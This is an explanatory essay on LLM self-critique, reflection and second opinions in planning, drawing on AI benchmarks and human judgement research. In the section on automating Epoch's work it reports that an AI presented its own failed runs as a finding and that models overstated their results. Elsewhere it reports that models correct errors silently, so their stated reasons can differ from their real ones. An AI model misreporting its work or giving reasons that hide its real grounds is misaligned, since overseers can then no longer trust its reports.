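Revising an answer can fix a mistake or introduce one. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)f - as.$$

When a model's first answers are right half the time, self-critique raises its accuracy if it fixes a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. At 90% accuracy, the share fixed must be more than nine times the share spoiled, so self-critique becomes riskier as first answers get better.

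Stav and colleagues measured how often a second look fixes errors and how often it spoils correct answers, using five models on several kinds of task. In one, satisfiability, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but it can be checked by going through the clauses. A second look removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct without spoiling any correct answers. The worst of the five models spoiled correct answers in 2.1% of cases.

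When the same Haiku model reviewed its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones but changed more than a third of the right ones to wrong, which slightly lowered its accuracy. On expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's review turned about a fifth of its answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but its accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

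Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily a person could check the answers in each of the reasoning benchmark's subtasks. Self-correction helped more on subtasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. It made little difference or did harm on tasks such as recommending a film, which are hard to check and need little reasoning.

Choosing a migration plan is somewhat like choosing a clue in Codenames, a word game that the researchers also used. One player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. In both tasks, many choices would work and none is provably right. Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The other four models scored higher after reconsidering, so a second look at this kind of choice can help. But an agent that changes its plan every time someone asks it to reconsider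 is probably not weighing the plans at all.

### Reflection that confirms the first answer

Many models now check their work while they reason, without being separately asked to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this checking changes. They collected 3,427 answers from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, found where the written reasoning first reached a possible answer, and counted everything after that as reflection.

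More than 90% of the reflections kept the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, when the reverse would be better.

Many of those confirmations were justified, because the first answer was often right. The count also leaves out any checking the model did before it reached an answer. So the result shows that models seldom change an answer once they've reached it, not that they can't correct themselves while they reason. For a planning agent, the equivalent of reaching an answer is probably writing down the first complete plan.

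Reflection was more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct solutions cut off after the first, second or later appearance of an answer, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on solutions with six appearances made the models about four percentage points more accurate than training on solutions with one. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting them. The researchers suggest that longer solutions expose a model to several ways of reaching the same result. If so, training on reflections helps a model more with finding approaches than with criticising them.

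### The same error in somebody else's words

The sceptics' second premise is that a critic is biased by reading its own plan. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested something close to this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. A model that corrects an error in the user's message but not in its own reply must have enough knowledge to recognise it.

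Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own reply or the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Some of the errors were trivial, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1.

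Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, probably because of their training data. That data is full of words such as "wait" and "however" that often introduce a correction, while the typical example in several common datasets for ordinary fine-tuning contains none. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank the average blind spot by 89%.

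Every answer in the test contained an error, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything would score just as well. Stav and colleagues' results show how much doubt can harm correct answers.

The blind spot also matters much less for models' own mistakes. When Tsui took errors from models' own work and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Those are the mistakes the models could have caught in their own work but didn't. In the remaining cases, the model may not have known better, as the sceptics' first premise predicts.

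This gives a rough idea of how much hiding a plan's authorship can help. If an engineer pasted the agent's plan into a new conversation as a colleague's, the agent might notice that the script never copies the newest orders, provided it had missed this only because the script was its own. It would probably still accept that the new host can carry a full Monday's traffic if it had never had reason to doubt it. Tsui tested mostly errors in mathematics and factual claims, so the percentages may differ for plans.

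### Options that aren't on the page

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models a more open task. Each had to write four new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing item.

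Only 22 of 128 first attempts passed. The models were then supposed to explain what had gone wrong with each failed item and try again. In 58 of the 68 failures that the researchers classified (85.3%), the models made the same kind of mistake again, even though a separate grading step had already identified the failed items, which is more help than a model gets in pure self-critique.

Chance could explain much of that figure, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Across this task and an easier one that involved finding existing trick questions, 85.4% of failed second attempts failed in the same way as the first, compared with 74.7% expected from random draws from the mix of failures. The models therefore repeated themselves somewhat more than chance predicts. Asking for a replacement without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three styles of reflection that Weatherhead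 and colleagues tried. Three of the eight models also did the grading, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with human graders'.

In one failure on the easier task, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrote that it was not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, although it is one of the test's original items. On its second attempt, the model submitted the same riddle with the same justification. Models can list the original items when asked, so the knowledge was available, but o4-mini didn't use it.

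Blocksworld critics have an easier job because the facts they need to check a precondition are already in the text. A model can apply the rule against copying only if it recalls the right item out of all existing test items. The question "Is there a better plan?" is harder still, since the better plan may be one that no one has thought of yet.

A test from October 2026 comes closest to that question. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. One of the ten, for example, required delivering a package to a city whose only truck had been removed. The instructions told the models that they could declare a task unsolvable, but they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) at the impossible tasks. They called a solvable task unsolvable just once in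 1,440 attempts, so they were almost always assuming that some plan would work rather than weighing up both possibilities.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all old and without built-in reasoning. Reasoning probably helps somewhat. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld puzzles. Current models may well do better, but the underlying problem would remain.

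The same researchers added a critic, another call to the same model, that reviewed each action before the agent took it. It identified none of the impossible tasks and never improved success on the solvable ones. About two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks still ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold, and another 15% ran out of time because the critic had rejected so many proposals. Bohnet and colleagues got better results with a similar kind of critic, perhaps because theirs worked through a whole plan and wrote down the state after every action. The per-action critic worked only from the conversation record and couldn't look up the current state.

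Checking a plan can take far less work than noticing that a better one is missing. To check an eight-step plan, a critic has to test eight sets of preconditions and compare the final state with the goal. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are $10^8$, or 100 million, sequences of eight actions. To be certain that no better plan exists, the critic would have to rule out all the other sequences, or find an argument that covers them together.

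The critic needs only one good example to find a better plan, but it has to generate that example itself. Its chance of mentioning a staged move therefore depends on the same distribution that led the planner to leave it out. A critical prompt changes that distribution somewhat, as other prompts do, and might make a staged move more likely, but the sceptics are largely right that it gives the critic no special access to missing options.

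### Choosing among the options

If the list does include a staged move, the agent still has to compare it fairly with the other options. Self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others, can bias that comparison. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less prone to self-preference and in some cases were more prone to it.

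Self-preference is hard to measure because when a strong model prefers its own answer, that answer may actually be better. An independent standard helps by measuring the quality of the work separately from the model's opinion of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do in their jobs. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

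The six models include some of the strongest available in late 2026, so an agent's plans will probably still contain faults for a critic to find. The result doesn't show whether the models failed to notice their shortcomings or couldn't fix them. The tasks also all come from one organisation.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which a first attempt needed criticism. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the failed runs contradicted its explanation, and it would have caught the error only by thinking of a different one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

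Epoch also tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models had measurements as well as their own criticism to correct them, but their write-ups still made the results sound better than they were.

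Self-preference may matter less when a model chooses among its own plans. One model wrote all five database plans, so favouring its own work gives it no reason to pick one over another. The problem arises when an engineer pastes in a strategy from AWS and asks the agent to compare it with the agent's own plans. Hiding who wrote each plan could help, especially if someone first rewrites them all in the same style and length, since a model may otherwise favour wording that resembles its own. But Tsui tested hidden authorship only for finding errors, not for choosing between plans.

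A model comparing two texts may also favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. The agent can check for this by repeating the comparison with the order reversed. If its recommendation changes, it has no stable preference between the two plans and shouldn't present the choice as a considered one.

Once an agent has recommended a plan, it is harder to compare that plan fairly with the others, because the recommendation is part of the text that the model continues. In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, inserting a single sentence in favour of the runner-up move usually changed the model's choice. An agent that begins with "The best approach is to replicate all week and switch on Sunday" has inserted such a sentence itself. Describing every option before recommending any would be safer, as would comparing the plans in a new conversation that leaves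 out the agent's earlier recommendation.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Agents usually justify their recommendations. One might write that a staged move would be too complex for a single weekend, while the Sunday switch balances speed and risk. This justification may not describe how the model reached its choice, though a reader would naturally assume that complexity was the deciding factor.

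In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into models' reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

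The effect also appeared on newly written problems, so the models had not just memorised the answers. It persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models had not simply ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity associated with these silent corrections. The models got better at spotting errors when the researchers strengthened this pattern and worse when they weakened it. A model can therefore sometimes detect a problem without mentioning it, which complicates the sceptics' view that a critic sees only what the planner saw.

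When nobody had inserted an error, the reasoning was wrong and the answer right in at most 1.9% of cases, so the written reasoning and the answer normally agree. This agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer, because a model that settles on the Sunday switch early and then writes arguments for it would also produce reasoning that matches its recommendation. That is a realistic possibility, since Okcu and colleagues found that a model's preferred move was usually settled long before the model stated a decision.

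An engineer can test an agent's stated reason by removing it and asking again. If the agent rejected the staged move because it had no way to direct customers to the right host, the engineer can say that such a tool already exists. If the agent then recommends the staged move, the stated reason was probably the real one. If it raises a new objection each time one is removed, it more likely made the choice on other grounds, although a plan can have several real drawbacks.

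### Turning a missing option into a failed check

Models are fairly good at applying written rules but poor at noticing what nobody has mentioned. So an agent could try to write rules that a list of plans will fail if it lacks an important kind of option. For the database, one rule might be that at least one plan must keep most customers working if the new host fails on Monday. The agent can check whether each of its five copying plans would do this and find that none would. It then knows that a kind of plan is missing, even though it hasn't yet thought of moving customers in stages.

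A more general rule needs no knowledge of databases. If $A_i$ is the set of assumptions behind plan $i$, the assumptions that all $n$ plans share are

$$A_1\cap A_2\cap\dots\cap A_n.$$

If any assumption in this set were false, every plan would fail. For each one, the agent can look for a plan that doesn't depend on it. In the example, the set would include the assumptions that the new host can carry the whole business at the first attempt and that the move must finish by Monday. Dropping the first suggests a staged move, and dropping the second suggests asking about the deadline.

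The comparison is easy, but the lists of assumptions come from the same model and can have the same gaps as the plans. It might help to list each plan's assumptions in a separate conversation, without the other plans in view, so that one list doesn't copy another. Specific questions, such as what has to be true of the new host, the old host, the customers and the deadline, would also serve the agent better than asking in general what could go wrong. Bohnet and colleagues' critic needed that sort of detail even to check plans for stacking blocks.

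Their results also suggest setting a stricter standard for approval. On the larger puzzles, the success rate was 79.7% with a single critique per plan. When the model critiqued each plan twice and accepted it only if it approved both times, the rate rose to 84.5%, almost the same as with a majority vote of five. This roughly doubled the number of calls. The stricter standard worked there because the critic's usual mistake was to accept a bad plan, and it hardly ever rejected a good one. With a critic that tends to reject good plans, like Haiku in Codenames, it would only discard more of them.

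## Second opinions from one mind

Asking a model to critique a plan twice is useful only if the second critique adds something to the first. Psychologists have studied this problem in people by asking someone the same question twice, with no new information in between. They have mostly used questions with numerical answers, because the errors are easy to measure and the answers are easy to average.

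### Two guesses, one person

In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group of 255 guessed again immediately, and another group of 173 guessed again three weeks later. Neither group knew they would be asked again. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues registered their methods in advance and repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 Belgian psychology students in the immediate group and 140 in the three-week group. The table gives the average squared errors.

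| Experiment | Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guess was worse than the first in every case, but the average was better than either. If the two guesses have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the squared error of their average is

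$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2+2e_1e_2}{4}.$$

The product $e_1e_2$ is large when a person makes the same mistake twice and negative when the two guesses miss in opposite directions. The averages in the table imply an error correlation of about 0.70 for immediate second guesses and 0.55 for delayed ones in the original experiment. In the replication, the figures are 0.80 and 0.69.

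Vul and Pashler concluded that a delay makes a second guess more useful. Steegen and colleagues could not confirm this, because averaging the two guesses reduced the error of the first by 48 points without a delay and 50 with one. The errors were less correlated after a delay, but the delayed second guesses were also much worse than the first ones, which probably cancelled most of the benefit.

### Assuming the first guess was wrong

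In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get different errors without waiting between guesses. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half the students just guessed again. The others looked at their first guess and followed four instructions: assume it is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Herzog and Hertwig call this method dialectical bootstrapping.

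A second guess can be much less accurate than the first and still help when the two are averaged. If the true answer is 100 and the first guess is 110, the average will beat the first guess as long as the second guess is between 70 and 110. A second guess of 75 is off by 25, but it brings the average to 92.5, which is off by only 7.5.

| Averaged with the first guess | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
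|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after assuming an error | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

On these figures, contradicting oneself improves accuracy a little over half as much as asking someone else does. Of the 50 students who tried it, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, dispute the middle row. Students who just guessed again gave the same answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for those who had to assume their first answer was wrong. The original analysis scored each student by the median improvement across the 40 questions, and that median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who just guessed again. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both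 groups had improved by 5.1 years.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They see no reason to discount the difference in how often people repeated their answers, since the instructions were meant to make people change their minds. The experiment shows that people can produce a different answer when asked, but it is still uncertain whether the instructions improve the average more than a plain second guess does.

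The third instruction may even do harm. In nine studies with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, asked people to estimate things like the share of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Before guessing again, some participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low. They were more likely than the others to make a second guess that was more extreme than the first, such as 80% after 70%. For most questions, this reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it. The instruction helped only when the true answer was extreme.

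Gaertig and Simmons explain this by distinguishing two ways of making a second guess. Someone who answers afresh draws again from the same range, so a lower guess will probably follow an unusually high first one. In their worked example, averaging then helps 64% of the time. Someone who has to choose a direction without knowing which is right starts from the first guess and moves away from it at random. Averaging then helps only 44% of the time.

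Suppose an agent estimates how long a database export will take. An engineer can ask the same question in a new conversation and average the two estimates. If the engineer instead tells the agent in the same conversation that its estimate is wrong, the agent has to decide whether to raise or lower it, and it may have no better idea than those participants which is right.

### Considering the opposite

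The instruction to assume an error is based on older research into how people weigh evidence. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. According to *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), some were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, while others were told to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its methods had produced the opposite result.

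The participants who tried to be objective were as biased as people in an earlier version of the experiment, and thought more highly of the studies that supported their own side. Those who considered the opposite showed no such preference, and their views did not become more extreme. The second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had similar results. Lord and colleagues also found that bias fell when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable, even without explicit instruction.

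A similar method reduces anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by such a number after listing arguments against it.

The instruction to make a specific check worked, but the general appeal to fairness did not. Bohnet and colleagues' critic likewise needed a detailed procedure before it could find faults in plans. The agent could apply the check to its own evidence. If the new host passes a load test on Saturday, the agent might take this as proof that the host can carry Monday's traffic. The agent should then ask whether it would have dismissed the test as unrealistic if the host had failed.

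The method is harder to apply to a choice of plan, because a plan has no obvious opposite. The opposite of switching on Sunday could be switching on Saturday, which would change nothing important. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) proposes that considering any plausible alternative outcome makes people less biased, because explaining one leads them to imagine several. So the agent could suppose, before it has thought of another plan, that a month from now most customers are still on the old host and everyone is satisfied, and then explain how that happened. The explanation might be a staged move or a later deadline.

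### Options that people leave out

Research on fault trees suggests that people usually can't tell when something is missing from a list. If they could, these methods would be of little use. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One for the database move might have branches for lost data, network faults, an overloaded host and "all other problems". If someone removes the branch for an overloaded host, a careful reader should judge "all other problems" to be more likely, because it now includes overload.

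Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault trees* that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of a fault tree. They also found that a branch seemed more important when it was split into two. The agent's list splits one approach, copying, into five plans, which may similarly make copying seem like most of what there is to consider.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) studied the effect again and tested three explanations for it. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The main problem was failing to think of the missing causes, and uncertainty about the branches made it worse. An "other" entry at the end of a list of risks is therefore poor protection, because the list's author is likely to fill it with whatever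 is easiest to recall.

People are not much better at listing actions. Charles Gettys and colleagues gave college students realistic problems and asked what could be done about them. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* reports that the students rarely came up with all the actions worth considering, and several studies repeated the result. One offered substantial payments for good performance, but the students produced neither more actions nor better ones, so low effort was not the only reason their lists were short. If the same is true of a model's lists, telling it to think harder about alternatives will achieve little unless the prompt also changes where it searches for them.

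### What correlated opinions are worth

Suppose that $n$ estimates are equally reliable, each with variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Independent estimates would have a variance of $s^2$ divided by their number, so the correlated ones are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

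independent estimates. At $\rho = 0.6$, ten opinions are worth about 1.6, and a thousand are worth barely more, because the formula approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$, or 1.67.

At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain offered €100,000 for the best guess at the number of objects in a container, and many visitors guessed more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed the 1.2 million guesses. They found that averaging five or even ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people.

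They divide each error into a bias that everyone shares, a bias peculiar to one person, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise. If the personal biases have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, an unlimited number of guesses from one person is worth

$$1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

people. This is the same ceiling as before, because the correlation between one person's guesses, once the shared bias is set aside, is $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. After van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of learning between guesses, the ceiling was between 1.46 and 1.57 people, which corresponds to a correlation of about two-thirds.

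Waiting between guesses seemed to help. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when they entered them several weeks apart. But visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

Asking more people doesn't remove a bias they all share. In 2015 the geometric mean of all the guesses, an average that suits such lopsided data, was still 86% too high.

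Plans need a different calculation, because nobody can average a disk snapshot with a staged move. An engineer with several plans wants at least one of them to work. Suppose that all $n$ plans rest on an assumption that fails with probability $c$. If it holds, each plan still fails independently with probability $f$. The chance that every plan fails is then

$$c+(1-c)f^n.$$

For the agent's five copying plans, let $c$, the chance that the new host can't carry the whole business on its first attempt, be 0.2, and let $f$ be 0.3. Each plan alone fails 44% of the time. If the failures were independent, all five plans would fail about 1.6% of the time ($0.44^5$). Because they all assume the new host can carry the business, they all fail 20.2% of the time, and adding more copying plans can't bring this below 20%.

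Suppose a staged move also fails 44% of the time, but for unrelated reasons. One copying plan and one staged move would fail together 19.4% of the time, so this pair is slightly safer than all five copying plans. Replacing one of the five copying plans with the staged move reduces the chance that all five fail to 9.1%.

These figures are too optimistic for two reasons. They assume that the company can return to the old host after each failure and try again, which TSB could not do. The staged move would also share some assumptions with the copying plans, for instance that the application's queries will run on the new database.

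### How often a model's errors coincide

The correlation between a model's attempts can be estimated from results on problems with right and wrong answers. If $p_i$ is the model's success rate on problem $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average, the correlation between two independent attempts, across all the problems, is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

It is 0 if every problem is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest.

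In the programming tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of problems on its first try and 55.6% within 200 ordinary tries. If it had a 40.3% chance on every problem, it would have solved over 99% within ten tries. If we assume its success rate was zero on the problems it never solved, the correlation between tries at the same problem is at least 0.54. Any number of votes from that model would therefore be worth fewer than two independent votes.

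The correlation also depends on the prompt. With PlanSearch, the same model solved 77.0% of the problems in the same number of tries, and its attempts failed together less often. This is a more encouraging sign that one model can supply its own alternatives than anything in the experiments with people.

Training can increase the correlation between attempts. Yang's small base model solved each of two competition problems in 11% of attempts, so you couldn't tell from a failed attempt which problem it was. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Its average success rate rose to 41%, but the correlation between attempts across these two problems rose from 0 to about 0.7. Yang chose these problems because their success rates changed so much, so the typical effect is smaller.

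Much of the recent evidence on different models measures how similar their answers are, which is only a rough guide to whether they fail together, because two similar answers can both be right. In the multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues (2026), repeated answers from one model were the most alike, followed by answers from different models and then by answers from different people. This is the order one would expect from the human experiments.

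Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' impossible tasks, also from 2026, are a more direct example of a shared error. The four models almost always responded as if some plan would work, so a vote among them would usually have been wrong, just as the whole crowd at the casino guessed too high.

### Starting again with the same weights

In one respect, a model is better suited to second opinions than a person. People who guess again immediately can remember their first guess, and in Vul and Pashler's experiment and its replication, the second guess was less accurate than the first even after three weeks. An agent in a new conversation has no trace of its first plan, so that plan can't anchor the second. Its second attempt comes from the same distribution as the first, so on average it is just as good.

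However, restarting the model leaves everything else the same. Three weeks later, a person may have read something relevant, talked to a colleague or started from a different memory, but a model's weights are the same in every conversation. If it proposes a staged move once in 5,800 plans, restarting it won't change that rate. In the casino study's terms, restarting many times averages out the noise but not the bias.

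Adding noise doesn't help with numerical estimates either. A higher temperature increases $\sigma^2$, which raises the ceiling $1+\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so averaging repeated estimates appears to help more. But the ceiling rises only because each single estimate has become less reliable. The error that remains after averaging them all is the same as before, or larger if the higher temperature also garbles the reasoning.

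Forgetting can also be a disadvantage. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues found that models give more varied answers when they can see their earlier ones. An agent should therefore keep its previous plans in context while it looks for a different one, and judge the plans in a new conversation.

Changing perspective might move a model further from its first answer than restarting does. In a separate study of the 2007 Swiss election, Herzog and Hertwig asked people to forecast each party's share of seats, then to forecast it again as someone very different from themselves would. Averaging the two forecasts improved accuracy about as much as dialectical bootstrapping had. The agent could plan the migration once as the database engineer and again as the customer support manager, who has to answer the phones if the switch fails on Monday. Both plans would come from the same weights, but the manager's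 might start from how many customers the switch can safely affect at once, which leads more directly to moving them in groups.

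## Assigned critics and real dissenters in human groups

An engineer who imagines a support manager's objections still has only an engineer's knowledge. Organisations can get objections from another person instead, either by assigning someone to criticise the plan or by listening to someone who already disagrees with it.

In devil's advocacy, a group assigns someone to argue against the favoured plan, whatever that person believes. The advocate might point out that the new host has never carried a full Monday's traffic, but doesn't have to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone lists the plan's assumptions and builds a complete counter-plan on the opposite assumptions. The group hears the case for both plans before it decides. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view, such as an engineer who watched a similar migration fail at another company, so it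 needs no procedure.

Dialectical inquiry seems the obvious way to get alternatives, but the result depends on which assumption the group reverses. The Sunday switch rests on the assumption that the new host can carry the whole business at once. A counter-plan that reverses this leads almost directly to moving customers in stages. If the group instead reverses the assumption that an export will finish by Sunday, it may end up with replication, which is another way of copying everything.

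Cosier (1981) argued that the fundamental difference between the two procedures is the counter-plan, and suggested that companies might get the same benefit from criticism alone. If so, groups that only criticise should end up with as many options as groups that have to write a second plan, and should make equally good decisions.

### Devil's advocacy against dialectical inquiry

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, traces this research to a 1969 study of dialectical inquiry by Mason, who wanted to expose managers' assumptions and give them a broader view of the planning problem. Fjermestad counts 52 studies since then. Case and field studies in companies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. One possible reason is leadership, which clearly played a part in the company studies but not in the experiments,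 where most participants were students. However, a company makes each decision only once, so a case study can't show what it would have decided without the procedure.

The apparent benefit of an assigned critic depends on what the comparison group did. In the "expert" condition, participants receive an analysis and a proposal from staff experts that nobody challenges. In the consensus condition, a group discusses the problem until its members agree. Some experiments also include people who get no help. The expert condition may be easy to beat, because participants see only one plan and have no particular reason to doubt it.

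Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan used consensus groups for comparison in a 1986 experiment. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reports that earlier research had found that groups using either procedure made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. In the 1989 paper's new data, groups using either procedure produced better assumptions and recommendations than their members did on average, while consensus groups did not. The procedures' advantage may therefore come from structured argument helping a group use the ability it already has. But beating the average member is a modest standard, since a group could do so just by adopting its best member's plan.

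In reviews of the experiments, devil's advocacy usually helps. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Intelligence services also use devil's advocates, and a systematic review in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* rated the evidence for the technique as moderate to strong.

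Whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better remains unsettled. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994), 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to write their plans. Devil's advocacy groups whose members tended to think in less complex ways made worse recommendations than the other groups. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and they were also more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier results.

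Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers set up the procedures. Many early experiments had people learn to predict an outcome from several clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of presentation affected the results, and questioned whether such experiments had represented either procedure properly.

Assigned criticism can also strain relationships within a group. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. A model that plans alone can at least repeat the exercise without damaging a working relationship.

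### More criticism, more options and better decisions

A critic can make a group doubt its plan without giving it an alternative. Researchers therefore need to measure criticism, alternatives and decisions separately, but only some have counted alternatives.

In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and an expert's proposal in groups that met in person or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more solutions, and chose a better one, than groups in the other two conditions. This supports Cosier's suggestion that a procedure can produce a counter-plan without requiring one. Perhaps a group with two complete plans compares them and stops looking for others, while a group that has heard only objections still needs a solution. Computer-mediated groups also considered more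 options than face-to-face groups but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

In an earlier experiment by Schwenk, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read a case about a company and proposed strategies for it. Some had only the case, while others also received an expert report, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, in writing or on video. The written critique led people to list more strategic alternatives than the written expert report or dialectical inquiry did. But people who received it listed fewer alternatives for the company's functional areas, such as marketing or production, than people who had only the case. So did people who received the expert report or the dialectical inquiry on video.

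An expert report may narrow people's search as soon as they see it, and criticism may only partly reverse the effect. The devil's advocate weakened the report's influence on people's final recommendations, but dialectical inquiry did not. The first plan in the planning agent's loop is like the expert report, because the model reads it before listing alternatives. A user could avoid the problem by asking for a list of approaches in a conversation that doesn't yet contain a plan, and using a critic only afterwards.

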